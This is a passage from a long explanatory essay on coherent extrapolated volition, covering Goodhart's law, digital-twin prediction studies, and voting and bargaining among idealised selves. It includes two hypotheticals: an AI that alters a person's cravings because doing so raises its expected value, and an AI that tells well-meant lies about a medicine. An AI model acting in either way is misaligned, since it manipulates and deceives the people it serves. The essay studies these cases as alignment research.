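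Suppose the true values of the options follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the AI's errors independently follow the same curve. The option that looks best out of 1,000 will have an estimated value of about 4.6 on average and a true value of about 2.3. If the AI searches a million options, the figures rise to 6.9 and 3.4. The estimate is about twice the true value in both cases, but the longer search still helps Fred because it tends to find a better option.

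The result changes if very large errors are much more common than very large true values. The option that looks best will then usually have a huge error, and its true value may be no better than average. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes a case in which optimisation makes the error grow without limit while the true value falls towards zero.

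A value missing from the estimate could cause errors of this size. Fred has never had to choose between breathable air and anything else, so a model built from his choices might give air no weight. This would hardly matter while the AI could make only small changes to the world, but an AI that could remake the atmosphere might destroy it for a tiny gain in something the model does count. A similar but harmless failure occurred in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an AI trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

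Maier and colleagues argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can find in advance the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, because this would require a mathematical description of the true goal. They therefore want developers to limit the optimisation of such systems, for instance by stopping early. The theorems they rely on cover particular families of probability distributions, and nobody knows whether errors about human values belong to any of them. But an AI that estimated Fred's values would not know this either, and would need some reason to think its largest errors were small.

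Uncertainty about Fred's values can also give an AI a reason to change them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an AI that can override a person's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI can achieve a value of 10 for Fred by leaving him as he is. It could instead make him crave something that is easy to supply. Satisfying the craving would be worth 1,000 if the craving counted as his real goal, and by his original values he would still get 9.5. The AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that the craving counts. The expected value of changing Fred is

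0.01 × 1000 + 0.99 × 9.5 ≈ 19.4,

so the AI changes him. Designers could remove this incentive by having the AI rely only on values that Fred had before it acted. CEV points in this direction, because its extrapolation starts from people as they are.

### Aspirations that people can check now

Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose an approach that would avoid most of this estimation. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, they argue that developers should train AI to meet a fixed minimum standard, which they call a floor. The AI's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and it must do so accurately, honestly and lawfully. It may not violate these constraints to get better results, and it can refuse when it can't satisfy them all. Above the floor, it adapts to people's different cultures and values.

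Kazeev and Phan chose these standards because developers can test them without relying on people's approval. They can score an AI's forecasts against events, judge a business plan by whether the business succeeds, and compare an AI's stated confidence with the model's internal probabilities. To test lawfulness, they would check whether institutions apply rules predictably and to everyone. None of these tests requires predicting what people would want after fifty years of growing up.

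CEV, by contrast, is "volitional all the way down" in Kazeev and Phan's phrase, because its final test is always what humanity would want. They point out that CEV still relies on part of their floor, since an AI needs accuracy and competence to work out what people would want if they knew more. But they would keep the AI honest even if extrapolated humanity approved of some well-meant lies. An AI that aimed only at good outcomes would learn to tell such lies, such as exaggerating how well a medicine works so that patients keep taking it.

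Kazeev and Phan disagree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues about negotiated standards. If many of the negotiators accept bribery, the negotiation may endorse it. Critics could reply that Kazeev and Phan's proposed floor reflects one culture's values too. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but answer that the facts, unlike attitudes to bribery, do not change with public opinion. This answer is strongest for accuracy and weakest for lawfulness. Some governments require AI systems to make particular claims, and a developer who thinks a required claim is false must either violate the floor or leave the country. The proposal is a workshop position paper, with no experiments to show that an AI trained this way would behave better.

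In the bleach case, an AI that met the floor would tell Fred what was in the glass. He could then decide for himself, so the AI would not have to guess whether he wanted water or bleach. This works when a person can understand the relevant facts and still has time to choose. It would not help the hunter-gatherer Fred decide what goal to give a very powerful AI. Kazeev and Phan leave disputes about ultimate goals to the many views that people actually hold, and say that competence should be measured by the user's own goal. An AI with the power to reshape the world would affect billions of people with conflicting goals, and the floor does not determine whose goals it should serve.

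## How well present models of individual people predict them

A direct approximation starts with a model that predicts what a person will choose. Researchers have begun to test such models, called "digital twins". They give a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, a record of one person's answers to many questions, have it answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. These experiments test only the first step of a direct approximation, which is predicting a person's actual answers. None of them measures extrapolated values, or tests whether an AI could separate a person's values from their errors or work out how those values would change.

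Early results looked impressive. In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from interviews and surveys of 1,052 people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that the agents matched people's answers to a major American survey 86% as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. In 2025, Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Digital twins built from it were 71.7% accurate on average, or 87.7% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers.

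*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains how researchers calculate the higher kind of figure. They divide the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency when answering the same questions two weeks apart. This accounts for people giving different answers on different days, but it doesn't show how well a model would do without any information about the person.

### A test with 164 new measures

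Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, news sharing and hiring by algorithm, and 1,784 people joined at least one. Before collecting the data, the team registered 164 outcomes to measure. It made each twin by giving the language model GPT-4.1 all of a person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

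Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the gap between the two answers, with the gap expressed as a share of the scale's range. If Fred answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and his twin answers 6, the gap is one-sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in line with people's, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

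| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model that knew nothing about the person. They were not significantly better than demographic facts such as age, income and religion (p = 0.37). These results make the earlier, higher scores look less impressive. The Twin-2K-500 figures imply that people were about 82% consistent with themselves. If they were equally consistent on the new questions, random answers would score 77% after the same division.

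### Why accuracy can be high when correlation is low

A model can be accurate without using any information about individuals if most people give similar answers. Suppose ten people rate a policy from 1 to 7 and answer 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. A model that predicts 5 for everyone is off by 0.8 points on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.87, but it doesn't distinguish the person who answered 3 from the person who answered 7.

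A model can also learn how people differ without becoming more accurate. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate how much they feel they lack control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins based on full records might answer 3 and 5. Those answers put the two people in the right order, but each is still off by one point. Similarly, in one of the studies, the full records raised the correlation for this feeling from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

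An average correlation of 0.197 is weak. If people's and twins' answers both followed bell curves, twins with that correlation would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Some studies report much higher correlations because they calculate them differently. Park and colleagues compared one person's answers to many questions with the answers a model of that person gave to the same questions. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that they want their family to be safe than that they enjoy being cheated. A model that reproduces this shared pattern can get a high correlation for one person without predicting how that person differs from other people.

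Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds on the Twin-2K-500 data. Across 17 tasks, the models' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, and the correlations within each person's set of answers were medium to large. The correlations between people on a single question were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

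The data may partly explain the weak correlations. Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning program on the same records, together with up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict. Its average correlation for other people stayed below 0.29. A questionnaire about personality and economic choices may contain little information about how someone will judge a luxury handbag. Zhang and Ma found that records closely related to the trait in question predicted personality answers nearly as well as complete records. An AI with years of observations of Fred, or a readout of his brain, would have far more information than any of these models.

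### Errors that look like agreement

Yudkowsky hoped that an AI might predict a population well even if it predicted individuals badly. Twins sometimes get group results right. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average. They point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the group result unchanged but remove any information about particular people.

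Group averages were often wrong too. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average differed significantly from the human average on 105 of the 164 outcomes. The typical gap was about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers compare this to the error from surveying only about ten people, but adding more twins would not remove the gap.

Using people's real answers to correct an average can't supply missing information about individuals. When Zhang and Ma corrected the average answer to each personality question, they removed nearly all of the difference between human and twin averages, but the correlations between people hardly changed.

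Twins' answers also varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes in the study by Peng and colleagues. The average gap between a twin's answer and that of the person it modeled was 0.252 of the scale, compared with 0.175 between the twin's answer and that of the same model with no personal information. Adding the personal record moved the model's answer in roughly the right direction but not far enough.

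An AI that relied on such twins to compute CEV could find agreement where there is none. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

### Twins that know too much

Language models have more knowledge than most of the people they imitate, and their answers tend to reflect it. Zhang and Ma used a task that tests whether an irrelevant number influences people's guesses about how many countries there are in Africa. One model gave the correct answer, 54, for 99.95% of its twins. In another task, people could earn the most by always betting on the more likely outcome. All the models did this, compared with only 30% of people.

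Peng and colleagues found the same tendency. They suggest thinking of twins as "hyper-rational, quasi-omniscient versions of humans", which may be more useful as well-informed advisers than as copies. Such a twin sounds rather like an ideal adviser, but being wrong about the present Fred does not necessarily bring it closer to the extrapolated one.

But the twins differed from people in their opinions as well as their knowledge. They were more willing to accept hiring algorithms and saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion. Perhaps better-informed people would agree with them, but nobody tested this. Peng and colleagues suggest that the opinions may come from the model's training text or from later training on human feedback. A twin of Fred may therefore replace some of his values as well as some of his mistakes. An AI that consulted such twins about how much power to give AI would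 have a particular reason to distrust their answers.

About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine in Zhang and Ma's scenario, but at most 9.4% of any model's twins did, among the models for which they report a figure. Psychologists treat such refusals as a bias against causing harm by acting, even when doing nothing is riskier. Someone who refuses might be making an error, or might sincerely think it worse to cause harm than to allow it. The twins' answers can't help an AI decide between these explanations, because most twins don't refuse.

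### Predicting a change of mind

Predicting how Fred will react to an argument is closer to extrapolation than predicting what he thinks now. In one study by Peng and colleagues, 1,001 people and their digital twins rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote an argument for the other side, and then rated their support again. The researchers wondered whether language models, which developers train to be obedient, would give up their opinions more easily than people.

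Instead, people moved an average of 6.17 points towards the other side, while twins moved 2.80. People's shifts also varied about six times as much as the twins'. People with extreme opinions tended to move less than people with moderate ones, but twins with extreme opinions moved more. Peng and colleagues think the twins' second answers may simply have fallen back towards the average. The instructions for people and twins differed slightly, which might explain some of the gap.

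In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can predict how people's views change after they read other people's arguments. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. Each person read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their view again on a five-point scale. The researchers had six language models predict this second answer from the same comments and a description of the person that included their first answer.

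The researchers found no significant bias in either direction for five of the six models, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. GPT-5 Mini's average prediction differed from people's average answer by only 0.01 points, but its prediction for a typical individual was off by 0.82 points, compared with 0.64 points for the best model.

The models predicted too many small changes. People more often kept their original view, but tended to move further when they changed it. The models also mostly predicted too many neutral views. Their rankings of which comments a particular person would find most convincing had almost no relation to that person's own rankings. A model's rankings stayed much the same whichever person it was imitating, while real people often disagreed about which comment was best.

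These models changed their answers too readily, whereas the twins in the basic income study changed theirs too little. The experiments used different tasks and different models, so nobody knows which difference was responsible. Either way, a project couldn't correct for these errors by assuming that language models always underestimate, or always overestimate, how much people change.

Other studies also find changes of mind hard to predict. *HugAgent* (2025), a test of how well models reason about individuals, found that models could infer a person's present belief reasonably well but struggled to predict how it would change. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used online discussions in which people had confirmed whether a reply changed their view. Agreement between models and people ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce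 and 1 is perfect. Novel content and assertive language swayed people more, while the models gave more weight to formatting and signs of credibility.

A model that is wrong about why people change their minds may still predict the result of a familiar argument, but it would be less reliable with the unfamiliar arguments Fred would meet in fifty years of growing up. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) warns that a researcher who studies such a simulated person will learn only about the simulator's quirks.

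### From three comments to fifty years

A long extrapolation would have to predict many changes, each starting from the result of the one before. Pohl and colleagues tested the start of such a sequence by having the models also guess people's first answers from their demographics, personality and familiarity with the topic. All six models got both the first and second answers significantly wrong. The researchers expect errors to build up over repeated rounds, which they call "simulation drift", but they tested only one round.

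This could happen quickly. Suppose a model moves every opinion 5% closer to neutral in each simulated year, while the real people would not have changed their opinions at all. After fifty years, only about 8% of each opinion's original strength remains. People who began at opposite ends of the scale now look nearly identical, and an AI relying on the model would report that reflection had brought them together.

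Better language models may reduce these errors, but the evidence is mixed. In Zhang and Ma's study, the newest DeepSeek model reproduced 11 of 16 known psychological effects, while two older ones reproduced 7. Pohl and colleagues found that larger models in the same family generally made smaller individual errors, but that newer and more capable models were not always better. When Peng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, the results did not improve overall. One possible reason is that the extra training that turns a language model into a helpful assistant also makes it less like a person. *Synthetic Personalities* cites evidence for this, though Pohl and colleagues saw no consistent effect in the one model family where they could check.

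A model that predicts a person poorly in the short term may still predict them well in the long term. Whether Fred changes his mind this afternoon may depend on his mood or on how politely someone argues with him. If he studied the question for years, these influences might matter much less than the evidence. It is easy to predict that a good student will eventually accept that a theorem is true, even when it is hard to predict which lesson will convince them. An AI could make long-term predictions like this well even if it failed every test in the study by Pohl and colleagues.

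This defence is strongest for questions of fact, where the evidence favours one answer. Fred's views on Steve, or on what kind of AI to build, might depend more on which experiences he had and in what order. Researchers can check a prediction of his present answer within minutes. They could check a predicted change of mind by following him for some years, but they have no similar way to check a prediction of what he would conclude after the reflection that CEV describes.

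### Representatives that deliberate for absent people

One existing system resembles the part of CEV in which an AI looks for agreement among people's wishes. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents take part in discussions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views. It can then join discussions while the user is away, submit an opinion, propose statements for the group to adopt and rank the proposals. A voting method combines the rankings to choose one statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site emails them a weekly request to review one of the agent's actions.

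By May 2026, the site's 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues scored the similarity of opinions within each discussion, with 1 meaning identical texts. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words.

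This suggests that when an agent has little information about its user's view on a topic, the language model gives its own usual answer. Longer memories did not help, since agents with them wrote slightly more similar opinions. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave those interviews may have differed from the others.

Low and colleagues acknowledge that diversity is an imperfect measure of faithful representation. Agents could write very different opinions and still misrepresent everyone, while faithful agents would write similar opinions for users who agreed. To test faithfulness, the researchers would have had to collect each user's own opinion separately and compare it with the agent's. Even a perfect match would show only that the agent had captured its user's present views, because the agents are not supposed to improve on those views.

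### Conversations with possible future selves

Another experiment resembles Muehlhauser and Williamson's proposal to extrapolate a person along several paths. Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who each faced a major decision, such as whether to become a doctor or an engineer. Participants described their lives and goals and uploaded a photograph and a voice recording. The system used these to create a talking portrait of each participant thirty years older, which spoke as if they had chosen one of the options and lived with the result.

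The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group imagined the future without an avatar. Two groups each met a single future self, who had chosen either the first or the second option. Another group met both of these future selves. The last group met both and a third, who had chosen something the participant hadn't suggested, such as becoming a professor of bioengineering. The system devised this option from the participant's stated goals and values.

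Participants who met only one future self were more likely than the control group to move towards that self's choice. Those who met both moved in both directions. Introducing a third future self made people more likely to choose the new option. The participants made the decisions themselves, whereas in Muehlhauser and Williamson's proposal the extrapolated versions would decide for the person.

The experiment measured what people said they would choose shortly before and after the conversation. It could not show whether the future selves were accurate, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues call them "simulations, not prophecies". Checking one would take thirty years, and even then they could observe only the life the participant had actually chosen. They also did not test whether the new choices were better, or closer to what participants would have wanted after longer reflection. Participants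 who found the conversation more persuasive were more likely to change their decision, but an avatar can be persuasive even if it predicts the person's future badly.

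## When a person's idealised versions disagree

An AI that could perfectly predict all of a person's possible future selves would still have to decide which to follow. A version of Fred who had spent thirty years as a doctor might advise the actual Fred to study medicine, while one who had spent thirty years as a musician might advise him to join an orchestra, even if both knew all the facts and reasoned well.

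Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that it is "unworkable" to define a person's well-being by what they would prefer if fully informed, although he later defended the appeal to informed desires. His first objection was that a person's informed selves could conflict. Muehlhauser and Williamson thought this was just as much of a problem for personal CEV.

### Too many voices

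Sobel begins by observing that what a person cares about changes over time. At twenty Fred may care most about adventure, and at sixty about his family. Even if both Freds learned every relevant fact and reasoned without mistakes, the younger might still think a dangerous voyage worth the risk, and the older might not. Fred therefore has many fully informed advisers, one for each moment of his life, and some of them give conflicting advice. If nobody has a principled reason to prefer one adviser to the others, the phrase "what Fred's fully informed self would advise" doesn't pick out any particular advice, so it can't define what is good for him.

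Muehlhauser and Williamson consider three responses. A philosopher could choose one moment and ignore the rest, but that seems arbitrary. The present is perhaps the least arbitrary moment, since the present Fred is the one who needs advice. But if he goes to sea at twenty, Fred at sixty will live with the results without having had a say. Choosing the present would also not be enough for CEV, because an AI can extrapolate the same Fred along many paths, and the resulting versions of him may disagree.

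A philosopher could also claim that all of Fred's advisers would agree once they were fully informed. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this is unlikely and would need a defence. The claim is plausible when the disagreement is about a fact, such as which box holds the diamond, but much less plausible when the two Freds disagree about how much risk an adventure is worth, because both already know the risk.

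The remaining option is to combine the advisers' views, which requires a rule for how much each of them has to give up.

### One adviser for every life

The conflict would disappear if a single adviser could know what all of Fred's possible lives were like and compare them. Rosati (1995) describes full-information theories as an attempt to move people from their limited outlooks to an "unlimited bird's-eye perspective", but she doubts that anyone could occupy it.

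Norlin illustrates her argument with two kinds of choice. Someone who chooses peach ice cream over liquorice has the same tastes afterwards, so one person can try both and judge between them. Someone deciding whether to become more attentive to other people's feelings or to live in "resolute obtuseness" is also deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. A normal person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser that could appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that it would have no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's similar point that the limitations removed by full information help shape people's capacity to value things as they do.

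Norlin objects that Rosati shows only that people have difficulty imagining such an adviser, not that one is impossible. In *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern surveys replies to Sobel and Rosati, including a 1997 thesis by Beaulieu, who argued that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate very different outlooks. Novelists give this some support, since a good one can write a kind character and a callous one convincingly and still prefer the kind one. But she judges from her own outlook, and another novelist who understood both characters equally well might prefer the callous one.

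Norlin also points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories that require an adviser to know everything about a person's options. Rosati might accept a theory that required only as much knowledge as the person could take in. CEV resembles this kind of theory, since its extrapolated people know more than they do now, though not necessarily everything. But a person can develop in many directions, and each extrapolated version has a limited outlook, so giving up the all-knowing adviser brings back the problem of advisers who disagree.

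### The same facts in different forms

Fred's advisers might disagree even if they all began as Fred on the same morning and learned the same facts. In Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy", a person must picture the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly. Velleman (1988) objected that the same fact can move a person differently depending on how it is presented.

Barbara McNeil and colleagues found an effect of this kind in 1982. They asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried a higher risk of immediate death but offered better long-term survival. More people chose surgery when the researchers gave the results as survival rates than when they gave the same results as death rates.

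Brandt's requirement that information be vivid doesn't determine how to present it. Suppose Fred is deciding whether to become a fisherman. The AI could give him a table of drownings per thousand fishermen, or it could show him a film of one drowned man's widow. The film is more vivid, but it may make drowning seem more common than it is. If the AI uses both, it has to decide how long to spend on each. One version of Fred might come away wanting to fish and another wanting to stay ashore, though neither has a false belief.

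An AI that runs a simulated copy has to present the facts to it in some form. The same difficulty arises for a construal, even though a construal replaces Fred's probabilities in a formula without presenting anything to anyone. The AI has to learn the values in that formula from Fred's past choices, and he made each choice after the facts reached him in some form. If the AI learned his values from choices he made after seeing tables, it might infer a different attitude to danger than if he had seen films.

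### Letting the actual person choose

In 2022 a philosopher proposed letting the actual person choose. On this view, all of Fred's fully informed and coherent versions have an equal claim to advise him, and he should follow the one he would choose to become if he could survey them all. The chosen version acts like a trustee, pursuing Fred's interests as it understands them, even where his present wishes differ. People reason similarly when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the sort of person who succeeds in it.

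The present Fred can reasonably make this decision, even though his ignorance was the reason for consulting better-informed versions of him. Every candidate has already passed the tests of information and reasoning, so he is choosing among good advisers and his ignorance can do only limited harm. He doesn't have to choose the adviser most like himself, and may choose a very different one if he sees it and realises that it is what he was looking for.

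The proposal gives Fred more control over his life than a rule for combining his versions would. It works best when he can understand the versions he is choosing among. If the hunter-gatherer Fred had to choose among versions of himself who had spent decades designing AI systems, he would have to rely on the AI's descriptions of them, and Velleman's problem would return. The AI could probably influence his choice through which version it introduced first and how appealingly it described each one.

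### A parliament of versions

Nick Bostrom proposed a parliamentary model in 2009 for a different problem, how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. In an ordinary parliament, a group with 51% of the votes can ignore everyone else. Bostrom therefore had the delegates bargain as if each proposal's chance of success equalled its share of the vote, although the proposal with the most votes would actually win. This gives the majority a reason to make concessions to smaller groups.

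Muehlhauser and Williamson apply the model to one person, Fred, whose extrapolated versions are the delegates. Trading votes helps when the versions care most about different things. Suppose one version gives 10 points to Fred living in his village and 1 point to him working as a farmer. Another gives 1 point to him living in the city and 10 points to him working as a teacher. If they toss a coin over each question, each version can expect 5.5 points. If they trade votes, Fred lives in the village and teaches, and each version gets 10 points.

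Muehlhauser and Williamson argue that Bostrom's parliament answers Sobel's objection because it provides a way to combine the voices. They accept that it may fail as a definition of what is good for someone, but say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. In a comment on their article, Yudkowsky likewise says that the parliament is appealing more because it seems to offer a computable way to turn several volitions into one, even within a single person, than because it is plausible as an ultimate theory of ethics.

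How much Fred could learn from the result depends on which of his possible versions are delegates. If most of his possible versions are mad, choosing delegates at random could lead to what Muehlhauser and Williamson call "a vote by the mad". A larger parliament would make this more likely. If 60% of Fred's possible versions are mad, there is a 73% chance that most of nine random delegates will be mad, and a 98% chance with 101 delegates.

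The designers could exclude idealised versions of Fred who have gone mad, but they would need a test for madness. A version who gave away everything he owned to live alone in a cave might have lost his mind, or he might have learned something that most people miss. If the designers exclude him, they have decided in advance that his kind of life is not worth recommending.

They also have to decide how many seats to give each kind of life. If the AI extrapolates ten versions of Fred who practise slightly different kinds of medicine and only one who plays music, medicine gets ten times as many seats. Allocating seats in proportion to the probability of each path would prevent this, but it would favour whatever Fred is likely to become. If he is likely to grow more bitter about Steve, bitter versions would hold most of the seats, even if he wishes he were less bitter.

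### Conflicts within a person and between people

In CEV, the AI leaves a matter open when people's extrapolated wishes conflict. But if a parliament can settle a conflict between two versions of Fred, it is not obvious why a parliament shouldn't also settle one between Fred and Steve. And if a vote would be a poor reason to override Steve, it may be an equally poor reason to override one of Fred's versions.

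One difference is that Fred has only one life. He and Steve can follow different careers, but Fred can't spend the same thirty years as both a full-time doctor and a full-time musician. Someone has to choose between the two careers, but Fred can do that himself, without a parliament.

Muehlhauser and Williamson don't think it is easier to compare how strongly the delegates feel just because they are all Fred. They describe the difficulty as a version, within one person, of the familiar problem of comparing different people's well-being. Even if the AI can put numbers on what Fred wants at twenty and at sixty, a point may not mean the same at both ages.

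Some of the reasons for compromise between people also don't apply within one person. Arbital defends giving everyone an equal place in CEV partly because this would prevent a fight over who controls the AI. Fred at sixty can't fight Fred at twenty, so the parliament has to be justified as a guide to what Fred wants rather than as a way to prevent conflict.

The designers could be consistent by using parliaments both within each person and between people. Arbital suggests something close to this between people, because a small group with a strong preference could spend most of its influence on one issue. For example, the people who care most about animals might be able to protect them even if the majority were indifferent. But if bargaining could settle every conflict, the AI would no longer act only where people's wishes agree, and that restriction was one of CEV's main safeguards.

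### When the bargaining fails

Delegates decide whether to accept an offer by comparing it with what they would get without a deal. According to Arbital, in Bostrom's original proposal this alternative is a lottery in which each delegate has a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, objected that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to harm the others. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to use the lottery, and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the danger, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

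Arbital's figures show how the threat works. Suppose 1% of delegates want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. If the best future is worth 1 to an ordinary delegate, the lottery is worth at most

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A deal that gave ordinary delegates nothing would be worth 0, so they would do better to accept it. The 1% could therefore demand control of nearly everything in return for not creating a hell.

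Cederborg's objection concerns a parliament of different people, but a parliament of one person's versions could have the same problem. One of Fred's versions might hate himself so much that he sincerely wanted the actual Fred to suffer. With 100 delegates and the same values, he could demand almost complete control of Fred's life in exchange for not making it a torment. Such versions may be rarer than cruel people, since every delegate advises someone whose life they once shared. But self-hatred is common enough that the designers couldn't ignore it.

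Muehlhauser and Williamson leave open what happens if Fred's versions can't agree. A safer fallback would be for the AI to leave Fred's life as it is. If every delegate had a veto, a hateful version could block improvements, but he couldn't threaten anything worse than the present. But this fallback favours versions who like Fred's life as it is, because they can get what they want by refusing every offer.

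### Three versions and three lives

Even a parliament of sane, well-meaning delegates may be unable to decide. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can contradict one another even when every voter is consistent. In this example, three versions of Fred rank three lives: medicine (A), music (B) and farming (C).

| Version of Fred | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
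| Extrapolated from age 20 | A | B | C |
| Extrapolated from age 40 | B | C | A |
| Extrapolated from age 60 | C | A | B |

Two of Fred's three idealised versions prefer medicine to music, two prefer music to farming, and two prefer farming to medicine. Whichever life the parliament chooses, a majority would prefer another. If it votes on two lives first and then sets the winner against the third, the third wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose Fred's career.

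A points system doesn't help here. In a 2006 thesis that Gwern summarises, Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties and cycles. If each version gives 2 points to its first choice and 1 to its second, all three lives get 3 points.

Any rule that treats the three versions equally and the three lives equally must declare a tie between the lives. If we rename the lives so that A becomes B, B becomes C and C becomes A, the first version's ranking becomes the second's, the second's becomes the third's, and the third's becomes the first's. The parliament therefore contains the same three rankings as before. A rule that chose A before the renaming would have to choose A again, because the rankings are the same, but it would also have to choose B, because B is the new name for the life it chose before.

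The AI could look for a winner by adding up how strongly each version values each option. Suppose the first version values medicine at 10, music at 9 and farming at 0. The second values music at 10, farming at 2 and medicine at 0, and the third values farming at 10, medicine at 1 and music at 0. Music then wins with 19 points, against 12 for farming and 11 for medicine. But if the third version's numbers were twice as large, farming would win with 22 points. Doubling them wouldn't change any of that version's choices, so the AI couldn't learn the right scale from those choices.

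Cycles like this may be uncommon. If each version were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, three versions would produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6%. Versions of one person probably agree more than this assumes, though cycles become more likely as the number of possible lives grows. A cycle is also impossible if the lives can be arranged on a line, for example from quiet to adventurous, and each version likes a life less the further it is from its favourite. The middle one of the versions' favourites then beats every other life. No such line fits the example, because whichever life is placed in the middle is one version's last choice.

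Simulation and direct approximation have the same difficulty with this example. An AI that ran three perfect copies of Fred would get these three rankings and find a cycle. So would an AI that predicted the rankings perfectly without running any copies, because the result of the vote depends only on the rankings. The disagreement is between Fred's idealised versions themselves, so a more accurate or more efficient procedure can't remove it.

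A poor approximation might hide the cycle. If the AI wrongly predicted that the third version preferred medicine to farming, with music still last, medicine would beat both other lives by two votes to one, and the AI would report a clear winner when there is none. The AI would also miss the cycle if it represented all of Fred's values with a single utility function, which can't produce a cycle because it gives each life one number. Whoever decided how to fit that function to Fred's conflicting choices would have settled the disagreement without a vote.

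### When an AI can leave the choice open

An AI that found this cycle could report the disagreement as spread and let Fred choose his own career. Muehlhauser and Williamson consider this an important difference between CEV and ideal adviser theories. They say that a philosopher who defines a person's good needs an unambiguous and plausible answer in every case. Personal CEV only has to help an AI learn someone's values with reasonable accuracy, so that people end up with a good future.

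The contrast may be too sharp, because some definitions are useful without settling every case. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* gives the example of baldness, which has no exact boundary. If some of Fred's informed versions recommend medicine and others recommend music, the commenter argues, a philosopher could conclude that neither life is better for him. An ideal adviser theorist could then leave the question open too. This would be a serious problem if informed versions often disagreed, because the theory would leave unanswered many of the questions that matter most in a person's life.

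Gwern rejects Sobel's assumption that an ideal judge must never make a mistake, and Campbell similarly hoped for a ranking of lives that was accurate without being perfectly precise. These replies help when one life really is better and the advisers are slightly wrong about it. They are less helpful when the advisers conflict though none has made a mistake, because there may be no correct ranking to approximate.

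The AI can leave Fred's choice of career open and still help him. All three versions of him would presumably want him to stay healthy and avoid drinking bleach, and the AI could act on that. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should keep the ability to decide which goals an AI system pursues for them, because a system that promotes a fixed idea of the good life can become paternalistic. That argument supports letting Fred choose his own career.

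An AI can't always hand the decision back. When two people ask for juice and a helper can bring only one kind, Arbital recommends one that both would like. If there isn't one, the helper should look for a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide whose favourite to bring. A coin toss is reasonable for juice but would be a poor way to decide what should replace CEV. If most people's extrapolated versions disagreed about the replacement, the AI would have little agreement to act on, however accurately it had predicted them, and Yudkowsky's rule against guessing would require it to leave the question unanswered.

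## How an adviser's own experience affects its judgement

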